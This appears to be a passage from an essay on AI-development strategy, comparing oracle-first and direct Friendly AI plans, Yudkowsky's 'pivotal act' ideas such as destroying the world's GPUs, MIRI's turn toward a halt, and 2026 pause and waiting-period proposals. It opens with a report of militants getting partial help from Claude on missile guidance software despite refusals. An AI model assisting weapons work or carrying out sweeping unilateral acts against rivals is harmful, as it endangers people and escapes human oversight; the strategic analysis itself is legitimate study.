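Current models can refuse some requests from outsiders. Digital Trends, citing The Washington Post, describes militants in northern Yemen who used Claude's coding tools while developing guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude blocked many of their requests but answered others. After a test failed, the militants came back for help finding out why. They never got a working weapon, and the refusals may have hindered them, but an oracle's owners, or anyone running their own copy, could remove such refusals.

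### Racing to the next stage

A finished oracle would show rivals that they could build one too, and would make its owners look likely to reach the next stage first. A team on the direct path has less to show before it succeeds, so it may attract less competition, though it still has to race everyone else.

In an open letter released in July 2026, employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. The letter, which the blogger thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, had 1,224 signatures from such employees by the day after its release.

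A commenter under StanislavKrym's post explains how a worried company can decide to keep going. If it thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well when it builds quickly, but only 60 percent when a competitor does, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. Its competitors may reason the same way about themselves. They cannot all be the safest company, but each will keep racing if it believes it is.

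In 2012 Armstrong suggested several ways to make an arms race less likely. Companies could own shares in one another, investment funds could require disclosure about AI work, and someone could offer rewards for publishing interim results. But it is hard to reduce every part of the risk between the first oracle and a Friendly AI at once. Publishing results, for example, may calm rivals who fear they are falling behind, but it also shows careless builders how to catch up.

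### An AI for one task

Even a perfectly contained oracle would not by itself stop others from building an unfriendly AI. In 2011 this was an argument for building a Friendly AI directly. Yudkowsky later proposed instead that the first powerful AI do one limited job that removed the danger, so that people could build a full Friendly AI later.

He had in mind a genie in Bostrom's sense. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds that it should be able to complete each order with a bounded amount of effort. Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) gives the example of an AI that can paint all cars pink without turning everything it could ever reach into pink cars. He wrote there that MIRI and related organisations had recently become more interested in sponsoring work on such machines.

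He gave several reasons why this might be easier than building a safe sovereign. The AI can question its user before and during the task if it recognises an ambiguity. It may also get by with limited knowledge and power. As Yudkowsky explains in *Limited AGI*, its designers can then try to stop it from running a dangerous search, which should be easier than making sure that the search returns the right answer. But more power is useful for almost any task, so they would have to suppress the incentive to acquire it in every part of the system. An AI without a forbidden ability may also be able to work it out from more general ones.

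By 2021 he expected that, within three months to two years of the first general AI, too many people would have code that would destroy the world once somebody turned up its intelligence. He thought the first team would have to use its AI to prevent this. He called such an intervention a "pivotal act" and wanted the least dangerous one that would be enough. A common example is destroying the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. One commenter imagined a milder order, telling the AI to give its operator the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects, disturb the world as little as possible, and interpret all of this as the operator intends.

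A limited-task AI and an oracle are intermediate machines meant to reduce different risks. The oracle lowers the remaining risk, r, by helping design the Friendly AI. The limited-task AI lowers g, so people can take decades over the design if they need to. Suppose the limited-task AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise cuts the interval risk from 34 to 2 percent. The chance of reaching the final stage is then 78 percent, compared with 63 percent for an oracle that has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and leaves the interval risk at 34 percent. The extra years of design work might also lower r.

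Yudkowsky had therefore come round to a plan much like the oracle-first path: build something limited, then use it to reach a Friendly AI. But he still thought that an AI weak enough to be safe would be too weak to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and in 2022 he wrote that "there are no pivotal weak acts". A supporter of oracles could reply that an oracle might describe an act that people could carry out but haven't thought of. Yudkowsky had said only that, as far as he could tell, no such act existed.

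Even a plan that would work might make the race worse before anyone carried it out. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that a laboratory intending to destroy the world's GPUs would create a lot of fear that it was about to wreck the world by mistake, and that other laboratories would become more desperate to carry out their own version first. The same could happen if an oracle's owners asked it how to shut down their rivals and the rivals found out, because the rivals would not care much whether the machine or its owners were going to act.

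### From building first to calling a halt

Yudkowsky's institute gave up the direct path in stages. It began in 2000 with the mission of creating a Friendly, self-improving AI, and in a 2011 video Yudkowsky still said that someone had to build one and that "someone" was the institute. In 2013 it broadened its mission and would build such an AI only if necessary. By 2017 its published strategy was to look for the least capable AI that could end the period of acute danger. The next year it stopped publishing most new research by default, partly because the results might help people build dangerous AI. At the end of 2020 Nate Soares reported that the research its leaders had been most excited about had made limited progress and senior staff had become more pessimistic about it.

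In January 2024 the institute announced that it had turned to policy and public communication. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It continued technical research, but with less hope that the research would succeed unless governments secured more time for it.

The plan to build a Friendly AI directly had lost its best-known advocate. Wei Dai, who says he was already arguing against the plan in 2004, maintained in 2025 that it had been a mistake even on what people knew at the time. He argued that a small team building a world-altering AI would face safety problems it could not recognise as problems, so the team's confidence would be a poor guide to whether the AI was safe.

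None of this vindicates oracles, because if alignment is too hard and time is too short, the oracle risk, o, rises along with f. MIRI's change of mind matters more because it weakens an old argument against building an oracle first, which was that people should work on building a Friendly AI immediately. Hardly anyone now proposes doing that, and a pessimist is more likely to compare the oracle with a halt to AI development.

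Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The group's longer plan has the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed, and that it relies on some far-fetched ways of preventing cheating.

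In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that people can build it safely. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that the first reason appears to assume that America pauses and China does not, so it does not count against a pause that includes both. The other two reasons would, but thezvi finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why he thinks people can build powerful AI safely.

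Governments could impose a halt after the first oracle instead of before it, by letting companies build one and then forbidding anything more powerful. This would leave as much time as necessary for Armstrong's experiments. But it would also require people to tell an oracle from an agent, and the same model can be either, depending on the program around it.

### Buying weeks and months

Some proposals are much milder than a halt. In November 2026 Amodei suggested a legal waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could also lengthen over time.

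As worded, the rule restricts capability research but lets a company use the new model for safety work. For two or three months, safety researchers would have help that capability researchers lacked. An oracle-first team would want to give safety research the same advantage, but here the law would provide it rather than the team's self-restraint. The boundary between safety and capability research would be hard to police, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more capable.

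Lifland likes the idea and thinks the wait should be longer. His group modeled the rule's effect, generously assuming that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that fully automates AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, applied throughout the same period, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. He stresses that all these figures are very uncertain.

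Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the delay is slightly longer. Anthropic has continued its research and development in the meantime. According to UA.News, Amodei concedes that smaller-scale research will make up for part of the delay, but not all of it.

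Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race. That can be true of Anthropic's lead over its competitors even if the world gains only a few days. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the world gains even that, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and have other work for its computers anyway. But Anthropic is using the time partly to better secure its model weights, and that benefit doesn't depend on how many days the delay adds.

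A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. In principle, such limits could keep AI within the range where, according to Armstrong, experiments would be most useful. But to enforce them, somebody would have to measure intelligence above the human level well enough to tell when an AI had exceeded them.

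Delay also has drawbacks. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan warn against taking a slowdown lightly, because faster progress could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. They want the government to prepare now for a slowdown it may never need, with measures that would do little harm if the danger proves smaller than people fear.

How long a country can wait depends on its lead. If American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead and each new generation has to wait 60 to 90 days, the delays would use up the lead after two to six generations, assuming that Chinese companies did not wait and that each delay shortened the lead by its full length. Amodei says little in his essay about international coordination, and Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could probably make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer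 than the American lead, so China would probably have to slow down too.
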